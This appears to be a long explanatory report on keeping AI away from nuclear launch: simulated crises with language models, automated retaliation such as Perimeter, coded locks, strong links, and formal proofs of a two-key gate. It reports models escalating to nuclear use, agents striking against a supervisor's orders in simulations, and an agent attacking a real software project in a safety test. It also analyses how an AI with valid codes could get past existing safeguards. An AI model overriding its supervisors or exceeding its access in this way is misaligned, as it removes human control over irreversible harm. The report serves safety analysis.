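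There is also no good way to show that an AI has become more accurate, because nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train or test it on. Software can also reflect its makers' assumptions. The Soviet Union had a program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. The program's bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces moved to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

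### Language models in simulated crises

The Cold War computers followed fixed rules. Researchers have studied how newer AI might behave by asking language models, AI systems trained to produce text, to lead or advise states in imaginary crises.

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put eight imaginary nations under the control of copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. In the scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run and Llama-2-Chat 0.4. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training for safety and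 following instructions, averaged about 20. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All these models are now obsolete, but the gap between them shows how much training can change the result.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used a richer game and newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

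In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The next table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached or passed each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
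| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, both times because the simulation, which sometimes imitated accidents, replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. Gemini reached it once, deliberately. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a time limit, compared with 17% of its open-ended games.

The rules help explain the high numbers. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so escalation was often the way to win. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says a newspaper headline was accurate in describing the models as "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", but Payne's tournament had no human players to compare them with.

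Two studies from August 2026 produced opposite results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. Eight models recommended actions from a fixed list. The researchers asked each model every version of a question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, although most far more often recommended threatening to use them.

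The answers were also inconsistent. For 24% of the questions on escalation, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some of its five answers and neither in others. On average, the models recommended one of these nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

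Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make one decision in a game they could win by nuclear attack, against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions stated that the model's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models launched in most runs under every condition. Others decided differently depending on the language of the prompt. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs.

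All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, but in Jensen and colleagues' study it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. In Payne's tournament it used tactical weapons in most games but never chose all-out war. These results depend heavily on the rules, the options and the wording, so none of them measures a fixed tendency of the model.

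For the same reason, a simulation cannot show how often a deployed system would cause a launch. The experiments put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons, which no state is known to have done. A model may also respond differently to an obvious game than to a real crisis. Touchent framed the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A military system would have its own training, instructions, data and software, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Much of the AI now entering missile warning classifies sensor signals and does not deal with strategy.

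The simulations do support the narrower claim that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. Telling a model not to launch may not be enough either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which agents carried out nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Outside simulations, an AI agent attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute found no resulting harm, but the agent's internet access had let its actions reach people outside the test.

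### Policy can fail when it matters

If machines can behave unpredictably, a government can respond by promising never to give them control of a launch, but it can also withdraw that promise or reinterpret it when convenient. A president who expects missiles to land in 15 minutes could set it aside with a single order.

Some arms control advocates therefore want more than a promise. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. It proposes that nuclear states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The proposal is close to a call for a launch barrier but does not specify a design.

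An AI Frontiers article objects that no leader would hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach high office rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. A democratic leader who proposed handing it over would face public outrage, and an authoritarian one would be even less willing to share power. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither had ever wanted the option they were giving up.

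*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is nearly as confident, and finds that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch. If both are right, a barrier would guard against a very unlikely event, and the effort might do more good elsewhere. AI Frontiers treats arms racing, misjudgement and weapons that leave leaders less time to think as greater concerns.

History makes this objection less convincing. Leaders have given up some control over nuclear weapons when they feared that an enemy might kill them before they could retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch in various circumstances, and that the Soviet Union arranged to delegate it through Perimeter. These leaders delegated to other people, not to machines, but their decisions show that a leader who wants to keep control of the launch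 decision may want guaranteed retaliation even more.

A machine could also gain control of a launch without any leader choosing to allow it. An intruder might take over a system, or engineers might connect an AI agent to a network without realizing that it reaches launch systems. A leader's pride would not prevent either. AI Frontiers itself concedes that governments could change or ignore the laws against automated launch.

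The article relies partly on how hard it is to alter a nuclear command system that is three generations old and cost billions of dollars. That difficulty is a kind of technical barrier, though nobody designed it as one. Modernisation will remove it unless engineers build a similar barrier into the new equipment.

A stronger objection is that a government can remove a barrier it has installed, just as it can reverse a policy. No design can bind a determined government forever, but removal can be slow. If the barrier is hardware at many launch sites, technicians have to visit them, and others may notice and object. A leader could change a written policy in the middle of a crisis, but would struggle to rebuild hundreds of launch systems before the crisis ended.

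### Deterrence and automated retaliation

The case against a barrier is strongest where a country fears a surprise attack on its leaders. Deterrence works only if the attacker expects retaliation. If a first strike could kill everyone with authority to order a launch, or cut them off from their forces, the attacker might hope to escape retaliation. A machine that could retaliate without those leaders would remove that hope.

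The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", for this purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the reported sequence:

1. Someone switches the system on. It does not run by default.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure look for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
3. If they find such signs, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
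4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are dead too, and passes authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
5. The official decides whether to launch.

Other accounts add that the people in the bunker would fire special rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter thus automated the transfer of authority but left two steps to people, who had to switch the system on and order the launch. These steps did not make it safe, because a nuclear accident combined with a broken communications link might have met both of its conditions. The official in the bunker would have had little other information and might have strongly expected to have to act. But as these accounts describe it, Perimeter could not launch by itself, so it would have been compatible with a barrier that required a human action.

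Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might need to automate more than that. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike could disable American command systems before the president gave an order. Lowther and McGiffin suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They have since repeated the call, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody has seriously proposed such a system.

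Their concern about time is reasonable, but an automatic response is a risky solution. A system that launched on warning would be exposed to every fault in the warning system, and might have acted on the training tape in 1979. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would avoid that mistake but lose the advantage of speed. If a state can wait for explosions, it can also wait for a person to decide, as long as some of its weapons and commanders survive. Britain, for example, relies on submarine captains with sealed letters. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points to retiring the silo-based missiles that a first strike could destroy as another way to reduce the pressure, since nobody would then need to launch them on warning.

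An automated system would also give an enemy a new target. A hacker might set it off, or disable it and prevent the retaliation it was meant to guarantee. Disconnecting it from the internet would help, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility succeeded against systems that were not connected.

Automation might also help a state threaten others. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a scenario in which Russia invades a NATO member and threatens a nuclear attack if the alliance responds. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia. But if a computer would launch automatically, Russia's leaders could no longer back down at the last moment. The logic comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve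 loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, after which President Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the effects of the automated threat with those of an equally explicit threat under human control.

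| Experiment | Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Expected risk of accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12 percentage points higher | Lower | 13 percentage points higher |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | No clear difference | Lower | No clear difference |

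Participants in the first experiment read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later experiments omitted that sentence to make the test harder. The politicians' answers matter most, since they are closest to the people who would face such a threat. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it. Support for defying Russia was about nine percentage points lower with automation, but the average shift was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. The 2026 article reports that automation made the threats more credible but doesn't separate the politicians' results from the public's, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

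The politicians reacted more to whether the threat was explicit than to whether a human or a machine would carry it out. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague warning from Putin. Making the threat explicit added about four points, and automating it added less than one. A state could therefore gain most of this extra credibility by stating its threat clearly, without automating it.

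The scenario also gave automation an advantage that it might lack in practice, by stating that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real adversary might have no way to tell whether the machine existed, was running or had a hidden off switch, and giving up control strengthens a threat only if the adversary knows about it.

Schwartz and Horowitz present their results as a warning that some states may be tempted by automated launch, not as a recommendation to adopt it, and they suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command. Giving up automation would therefore put a state at some disadvantage if it wanted to coerce others. The disadvantage would be much smaller if the state only wanted to deter an attack on itself, provided that some of its weapons and some of the people who control them could survive a first strike. A state with few submarines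 and a vulnerable capital has more reason to hesitate before giving up automation.

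## The locks and procedures that already prevent unauthorised launch

American nuclear weapons have two kinds of built-in protection. Use control stops unauthorised people from using a weapon, and detonation safety stops an accident from setting one off. Both consist largely of open switches in the circuit that arms the warhead. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains why Sandia, the laboratory responsible for those circuits, insisted on separate hardware for each. A use-control switch should close soon after a valid order arrives so that the weapon is ready in time, while a safety switch should stay open as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target.

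Nobody designed these safeguards with AI in mind. Whether one would stop an AI depends on what closes its switch, which may be a secret code, a physical event such as a missile's acceleration, or an action by a person.

### Keeping the weapon in pieces

The simplest safeguard, used on the earliest American nuclear bombs, was to keep the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. Crews often inserted it in flight. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon did not exist until someone assembled it. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was physically impossible because the capsule had not been inserted.

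Assembly took time, and the military feared a surprise attack, so it wanted weapons that were ready immediately. From the late 1950s, factories sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon with the high explosive. Switches and locks then had to provide the protection that had come from keeping the two apart. A 1959 Sandia study, which appears in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), concluded that safety had become "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", and that designers had to give up some safety to have useful weapons.

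### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It grew out of safety work at Sandia, which was fitting missile warheads with switches that closed only when they sensed the acceleration of flight. These switches were useless in a demolition charge, which soldiers put in place by hand. According to Stevens, the engineer Don Wilkes invented a switch that closed when it received a set series of electrical pulses.

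Harold Agnew, a weapon designer at Los Alamos, saw that the switch could also solve a political problem. In December 1960 he travelled with a congressional committee that was worried about who had real custody of the American weapons in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged individual might fire one, and President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were in hand. Some official studies in 1961 had opposed any new hardware on the grounds that guards and procedures were enough.

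Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes a memo from the science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which lists four possible aims in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
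3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

Existing measures already met part of the first aim. Wiesner warned that no available lock could fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

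The first PALs used a four-digit code. Later models use six digits and reportedly disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong entries. Without such a limit, a machine that entered 1,000 codes a second could try all one million six-digit codes in under 17 minutes. With a limit of ten tries, its chance of success would be one in 100,000 however fast it worked.

Bellovin (2004) lists the people a PAL should stop: enemies, terrorists, allies, and American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure. Bellovin also quotes a weapon designer's view that bypassing a PAL should be as hard as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

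But a lock restrains only people who do not have the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to use, and as exposed to misuse, as it was before it had a lock.

### Two people and two keys

Under the two-person rule, nobody can arm or launch a nuclear weapon alone. Equipment can enforce the rule. The key switches in a Minuteman control centre are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once, and some locks need two codes entered at nearly the same time, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

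The two-person rule gives much less protection when the same thing misleads both people. Two officers who receive a false order with valid codes will probably both turn their keys, because they have trained to do that.

### Sensors that respond to flight

Environmental sensors keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the physical conditions of real delivery. Between 1959 and 1961 Sandia ran a hurried programme to fit them to the warheads bound for Europe. The programme's main device was an inertial switch, in which acceleration pushed a piston into a cylinder against a restricted flow of air. A brief jolt barely moved the piston, but the sustained thrust of a rocket engine drove it far enough to close the switch. Manufacturers had to keep the piston's diameter accurate to within 20 millionths of an inch.

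Engineers called these devices "goof-proofers" because they guarded against handling mistakes. Stevens heard that someone had bluntly told a senior Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel.

The sensors can distinguish a warhead in flight from one on a lorry, but not an authorised flight from an unauthorised one, because the acceleration is the same. Bombs are a harder case, because a bomb that falls out of a damaged aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one the crew drops on purpose.

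### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the potential explosion at nearly 3.8 million tons of TNT.

On one bomb, the break-up pulled out the safing pins, the generator started to supply power, and the parachute opened, all steps towards detonation that normally needed a crew. The bomb landed almost intact with its arm/safe switch still on "safe", and this switch prevented the explosion. In a memo quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2013), Parker Jones of Sandia later wrote that three of the four safety devices had failed, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Other accounts list six devices, but most agree that all except one had operated.

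The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the arm/safe switch to "armed" and broke the electrical contacts needed for a detonation.

Several of the first bomb's safeguards did what they would have done in a deliberate drop, because the accident reproduced the conditions of one, so it is slightly misleading to say they "failed". This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Four layers that the same event can defeat protect little better than a single layer. The bomb was safe only because its last switch needed a separate arming signal that nobody had sent.

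That kind of switch was not very dependable either. In 1962 staff found that four bombs unloaded from an aircraft had their arming switches in the armed position. Stevens reports that investigators spent months tracing the cause to a loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft. The nut had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the crew's control box. With the same fault on the B-52 over Goldsboro, the switch that prevented a nuclear detonation in North Carolina might already have been closed.

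### One-point safety and the Walske criteria

A fire or crash can also set off a weapon's high explosive without any signal passing through the arming circuit. A nuclear weapon normally needs its explosive to detonate in a precisely coordinated way. The one-point safety rule requires that, if the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. This protection depends on the warhead's physical design and needs no switch.

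The rule held in 1966, when a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. When two of the bombs hit the ground, their high explosive went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the crash destroyed four bombs, again without a nuclear explosion.

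By then officials were already rewriting the limits on electrical failure. A typical requirement capped the chance of premature detonation at one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon to the weapon laboratories, saw that no politician could defend this in public if the limit applied per weapon. A stockpile of 10,000 weapons would then have a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion.

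Walske and Sandia's engineers therefore worked backwards from a national risk that they thought people would accept. In March 1968 Walske issued these limits:

| Situation | Maximum chance of premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch | 1 in 1 billion per warhead lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions, before launch | 1 in 1 million per warhead exposure or accident |
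| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

If 10,000 weapons each met Walske's limit for normal conditions, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would be one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. If a weapon lasts ten years, this is about one in a million a year for the whole stockpile. The United States had 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had exposed a single warhead that met Walske's limit for accidents, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about one in 31,000. Many of the weapons in those accidents were older designs not built to this standard.

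The wording of the criteria limits how far they apply to AI. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes them as covering detonations caused by malfunctions "in the absence of any input signals" other than specified ones, such as those for monitoring. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives a more recent version that applies only before the weapon receives its enabling signals. So "one in a billion" has never been an estimate of the chance that a person or an AI sends the right signals without authority.

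### Arguing for numbers that nobody could test

Nobody can show by experiment that a warhead meets these limits. Wolfgang estimates that verifying even a one-in-a-million failure rate would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons would ever use. Accident tests also destroy the hardware, and Donnell says no number of them could cover every combination of fire, crushing and stray electricity.

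One approach was to combine several safety devices. If two devices each fail in one accident out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one accident out of a million. A third device lowers the rate to one in a billion for normal conditions. Engineers can test a one-in-1,000 failure rate with a manageable number of parts.

The calculation holds only if the two devices fail independently, and Goldsboro had shown how easily that assumption could be wrong. If a shared weakness makes both devices fail in one accident out of 100,000, the overall risk rises to about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, even though each device still passes its own test.

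Stevens, who became head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, distrusted weapon contractors' calculations. Some gave failure probabilities as low as one in 100 billion, though no accident data could support them. To find out how hard a complete analysis would be, Stevens's staff drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches roughly like those of an early nuclear weapon. They had Sandia's fastest scientific computer look for every way the stove could turn on by mistake, but there were far too many to examine. Stevens and a colleague at Livermore agreed to stop putting probabilities in their safety analyses.

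Sandia's tests also showed that a fire could create electrical connections that were on no diagram, because the plastic around circuit boards could char and start to conduct electricity. Designers had expected a fire to make a weapon harmless by melting its soldered joints and breaking the circuit. Adding up the failure rates of individual parts could not reveal the new connections, since they did not exist until the fire made them.

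Sandia's engineers therefore stopped trying to calculate everything a weapon might do in a fire and looked for a design whose behaviour they could predict from simple physics. Stevens wanted to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. The official limits remained, but the argument that weapons met them now rested mainly on a few parts that people could understand and test.

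### Strong links, weak links and a unique signal

The design that Sandia's engineers conceived in 1969 puts the parts essential for a nuclear explosion inside a barrier that blocks electrical and other energy. It then combines three elements:

- A strong link is a rugged switch in the barrier. It stays open through crashes, fires and electrical faults, and closes only on the correct signal.
- A unique signal is the pattern that closes a strong link. Engineers choose a pattern that aircraft wiring, lightning and damaged circuits are extremely unlikely to produce.
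- A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early in an accident. A common example is a capacitor made of materials with a low melting point.

In a fire, the weak link has to fail and disable the weapon before the heat can damage the strong links. Wolfgang compares this to a race between an ice-cream bar and a steel combination lock, in which the ice cream melts first.

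The pattern for a strong link often has 24 two-way steps, which gives 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Most strong links also allow only one try, so a single wrong step locks the mechanism. Weapons typically have two strong links of different types with different patterns, so that a single cause is less likely to make both fail. Sandia named the first-generation pair the Intent Stronglink, which represented a human decision, and the Trajectory Stronglink, which represented the weapon's flight.

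A Sandia report, *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, describes the signal's purpose as "unambiguous communication of intent to detonate". This is close to what a launch barrier would need. The signal's pattern rules out lightning and short circuits, so the only likely source is equipment built to send it, but the pattern does not show that a person operated that equipment. In 1969 this hardly mattered, because no machine could have decided to operate it. An AI that controlled the equipment could send the correct signal without any human involvement.

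### When readiness won

The armed services have often put "always" before "never", even when a safeguard was available or already installed.

The best-known and most disputed example comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, who wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had once set the codes for all its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews could launch faster. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman launch. Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons for NATO, so setting the codes to zeros on missiles in the United States would not have violated it. An article from American Military University that repeats Blair's account wrongly says the order covered every American nuclear weapon.

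The public evidence does not settle who is right. Blair had direct experience of the system, and those responsible for the practice he described had strong reasons to deny it. Whether or not his account is accurate, it illustrates a real weakness, because an inspector who checked only the hardware could not tell a lock set to a code that everyone knows from a lock that works.

American missile submarines went without externally controlled codes for much longer. The Navy argued that a submarine might lose contact with its commanders during a war, and that a missing code could then prevent an authorised launch. It relied instead on the number of crew members needed for a launch and on the absence of foreign troops who might seize the weapons. The United States did not decide to add coded controls until the 1990s, with a target date of 1997. Submarine missiles therefore had the weakest technical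 protection against unauthorised launch for more than three decades, even though they were the weapons best able to survive an attack and so had the least need to be launched quickly.

Stevens describes a smaller case from when F-4 fighters carried B61-5 bombs on alert for NATO. The bomb had the new strong links, but the ageing aircraft could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted ground crews to send it as late as they could. The Air Force instead left the bombs on alert with that safety device bypassed, so one of the two features that prevented an accidental nuclear explosion was out of use in peacetime.

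Older weapons also stayed in service without the improvements. In the mid-1970s Sandia named four types that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history published in 1987 still listed the same four as a concern. Even in 1998, according to Plummer and Greenwood, the oldest weapons in the stockpile had no strong links that used a unique signal, partly because there was no room for them. A government that decided to build a launch barrier might have to wait decades before every weapon had one.

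### Locks in other countries

Far less is public about other nuclear states. Analysts believe that Russian weapons have coded locks and that the General Staff holds codes needed to release them. French weapons also reportedly need codes. Pakistan says it has developed its own coded locks.

Britain has relied more on trust. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. British submarine crews reportedly need no code from outside the vessel to launch, which would let a captain act on a sealed letter if the government had been destroyed. It also makes the crew the main barrier to an unauthorised launch.

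India, like China, has traditionally kept many warheads apart from its missiles, which gives the same kind of protection that early American bombs had. An AI cannot launch a warhead stored several miles from its missile. Both countries are weakening this safeguard as they put more weapons on submarines and keep more at higher readiness. No reliable public account exists of the locks on Israeli or North Korean weapons.

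### What these safeguards would do against an AI

The next table compares an AI that has reached part of a launch system but has no codes with one that can also send valid codes and signals.

| Safeguard | AI without codes | AI with valid codes and signals |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead stored apart from missile | Stops it | Stops it until people join the two |
| PAL | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Two keys turned by two people | Stops it, if nothing else can send the launch signal | Stops a direct launch, but crews may obey a false order |
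| Environmental sensors | Prevent arming before flight | Do not stop it once the missile flies |
| Strong links and unique signal | Stop it | Do not stop it |
| Weak links and one-point safety | Irrelevant, because they guard against accidents | Irrelevant |

The existing American safeguards are strong against an AI that does not have the codes. Intelligence helps little in guessing a code when the lock allows only a few tries, and software cannot turn a metal key that has no motor attached. But coded locks do not stop an AI that has the codes, so an AI that stored, composed or relayed launch orders might get past several safeguards at once. The remaining physical barriers require a person to move something, and even these depend on that person doubting an order that looks genuine.

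Modernisation could move more AI systems into the right-hand column. Plummer and Greenwood explain that strong links have remained mechanical because mechanical devices behave predictably, so the last switches inside a warhead may change little, but the equipment that signals them to close is changing much more. Shanahan counts over 100 separate NC3 systems in the Air Force alone, and many other military networks feed or could feed into them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports proposals to include commercial systems as well. Some experts it consulted considered any weakening of the existing fail-safes unacceptable.

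A single update could let an attacker or a faulty AI alter 400 software locks in an afternoon, whereas technicians have to visit each mechanical switch to alter it. A mistake in such an update would cause failures across the whole force at once. Networked software lets operators change codes quickly and notice faults sooner, but each new connection gives an AI another possible route to the equipment that holds the codes.

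The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier safety reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Sandia's engineers could examine a strong link on its own and predict what it would do, but nobody can do this with a large trained model. A barrier that depends on predictable behaviour would therefore have to keep such models outside it.

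## What a formal proof can guarantee and what it assumes

Sandia's engineers trusted a strong link because it was simple enough to predict. Formal verification extends that approach to logic and software by proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification, the exact statement of what the system must and must not do. A proof covers every case rather than the sample that testing covers, so an absolute technical guarantee against an AI launch requires some kind of proof.

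The model describes mathematically the states the system can be in and how it moves between them. The assumptions are claims about the world that the proof relies on but does not establish, such as that a processor carries out its instructions correctly. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model and the assumptions to the specification, and a computer can check every step.

A formal proof shows that if the model is accurate and the assumptions hold, the system will always meet the specification. This conditional statement is absolute, so an AI cannot find an exception to it, just as it cannot find an even prime number greater than two. But the guarantee can fail in practice, because the model may be inaccurate, an assumption may be false, or the specification may not express what people wanted.

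### A launch gate with 24 states

Imagine a gate that passes on a launch signal only after two officers turn their keys at nearly the same time. Key A and key B can each be home or turned. A timer reads "idle", "in time" or "expired", and the output is off or on. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. The gate starts with both keys home, the timer idle and the output off, and it follows five rules:

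1. When someone turns one key, the timer starts and reads "in time".
2. If someone turns the other key while the timer reads "in time", the output comes on and the timer stops at that reading.
3. If the time limit passes first, the timer reads "expired" and the output stays off.
4. If someone turns back either key while the output is on, the output goes off and the timer reads "expired".
5. The timer returns to "idle" only when both keys are home.

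Under the specification, the output may be on only if both keys are turned and the timer reads "in time". The output is on in 12 of the 24 states, and the specification allows only one of those 12.

To check the gate, one starts from its first state and follows every rule until no new states appear. Only seven ever do:

| State | Key A | Key B | Timer | Output | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
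| 1 | Home | Home | Idle | Off | 2, 3 |
| 2 | Turned | Home | In time | Off | 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | Home | Turned | In time | Off | 1, 4, 6 |
| 4 | Turned | Turned | In time | On | 5, 6 |
| 5 | Turned | Home | Expired | Off | 1, 7 |
| 6 | Home | Turned | Expired | Off | 1, 7 |
| 7 | Turned | Turned | Expired | Off | 5, 6 |

The output is on only in state 4, where both keys are turned and the timer reads "in time". No rule leads from a state in the table to one outside it, which is a complete proof that the gate can never reach any of the 11 forbidden states.

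The proof covers only the "never" half of the always/never requirement. A gate whose output never came on would also pass. The "always" half needs a separate specification, requiring the output to come on whenever someone turns the second key in time. The table shows that the gate meets this specification too, because turning the second key in state 2 or 3 leads to state 4.

A proof can succeed and still mislead, as a small design mistake shows. Suppose the engineer forgot the second part of rule 4, so the timer still reads "in time" after an officer turns back one key. Two officers cancel a launch by turning back one key, but leave the other turned. A week later, one of them returns alone and turns the first key again. The output comes on, although nobody turned the two keys at nearly the same time. The proof still succeeds because the specification requires only that both keys are turned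 and the timer reads "in time". The specification is at fault because it refers to the timer's reading, when its author meant the time that had actually passed.

### What the 24 states leave out

Even the corrected gate could allow a launch that nobody wanted, in at least four ways.

A short circuit could send current to the output while both keys are in the home position, a state the proof ruled out because its model had no rule for short circuits. A loose nut armed four bombs in a similar way in 1962.

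If the gate runs on software, someone could replace that software, and the proof would apply only to the old program.

A pair of motors could turn the keys and satisfy the specification as well as two officers would, because the model records each key's position but not who or what moved it.

Finally, an AI could send a forged order with valid codes, and two officers could obey it even though every part of the gate worked correctly.

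Engineers can address the first two problems by adding faults to the model. If they add a rule that any one switch may short-circuit, a gate with a single output switch fails the check, and a gate with two switches in series passes. If they allow two short circuits at once, the two-switch gate fails too, so someone has to decide which faults to model. More detail about the circuit would not help with the motors or the forged order. In those cases the specification is too weak because it concerns keys, while people care about who decided to launch and why.

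### Proofs of real software

The kernel of an operating system controls everything else on a computer, including which parts of memory each program can use. seL4 is a very small kernel, and in 2009 its developers completed a proof that its code behaves as its specification requires. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, records 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C. The proof covered 7,500 of them and took 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

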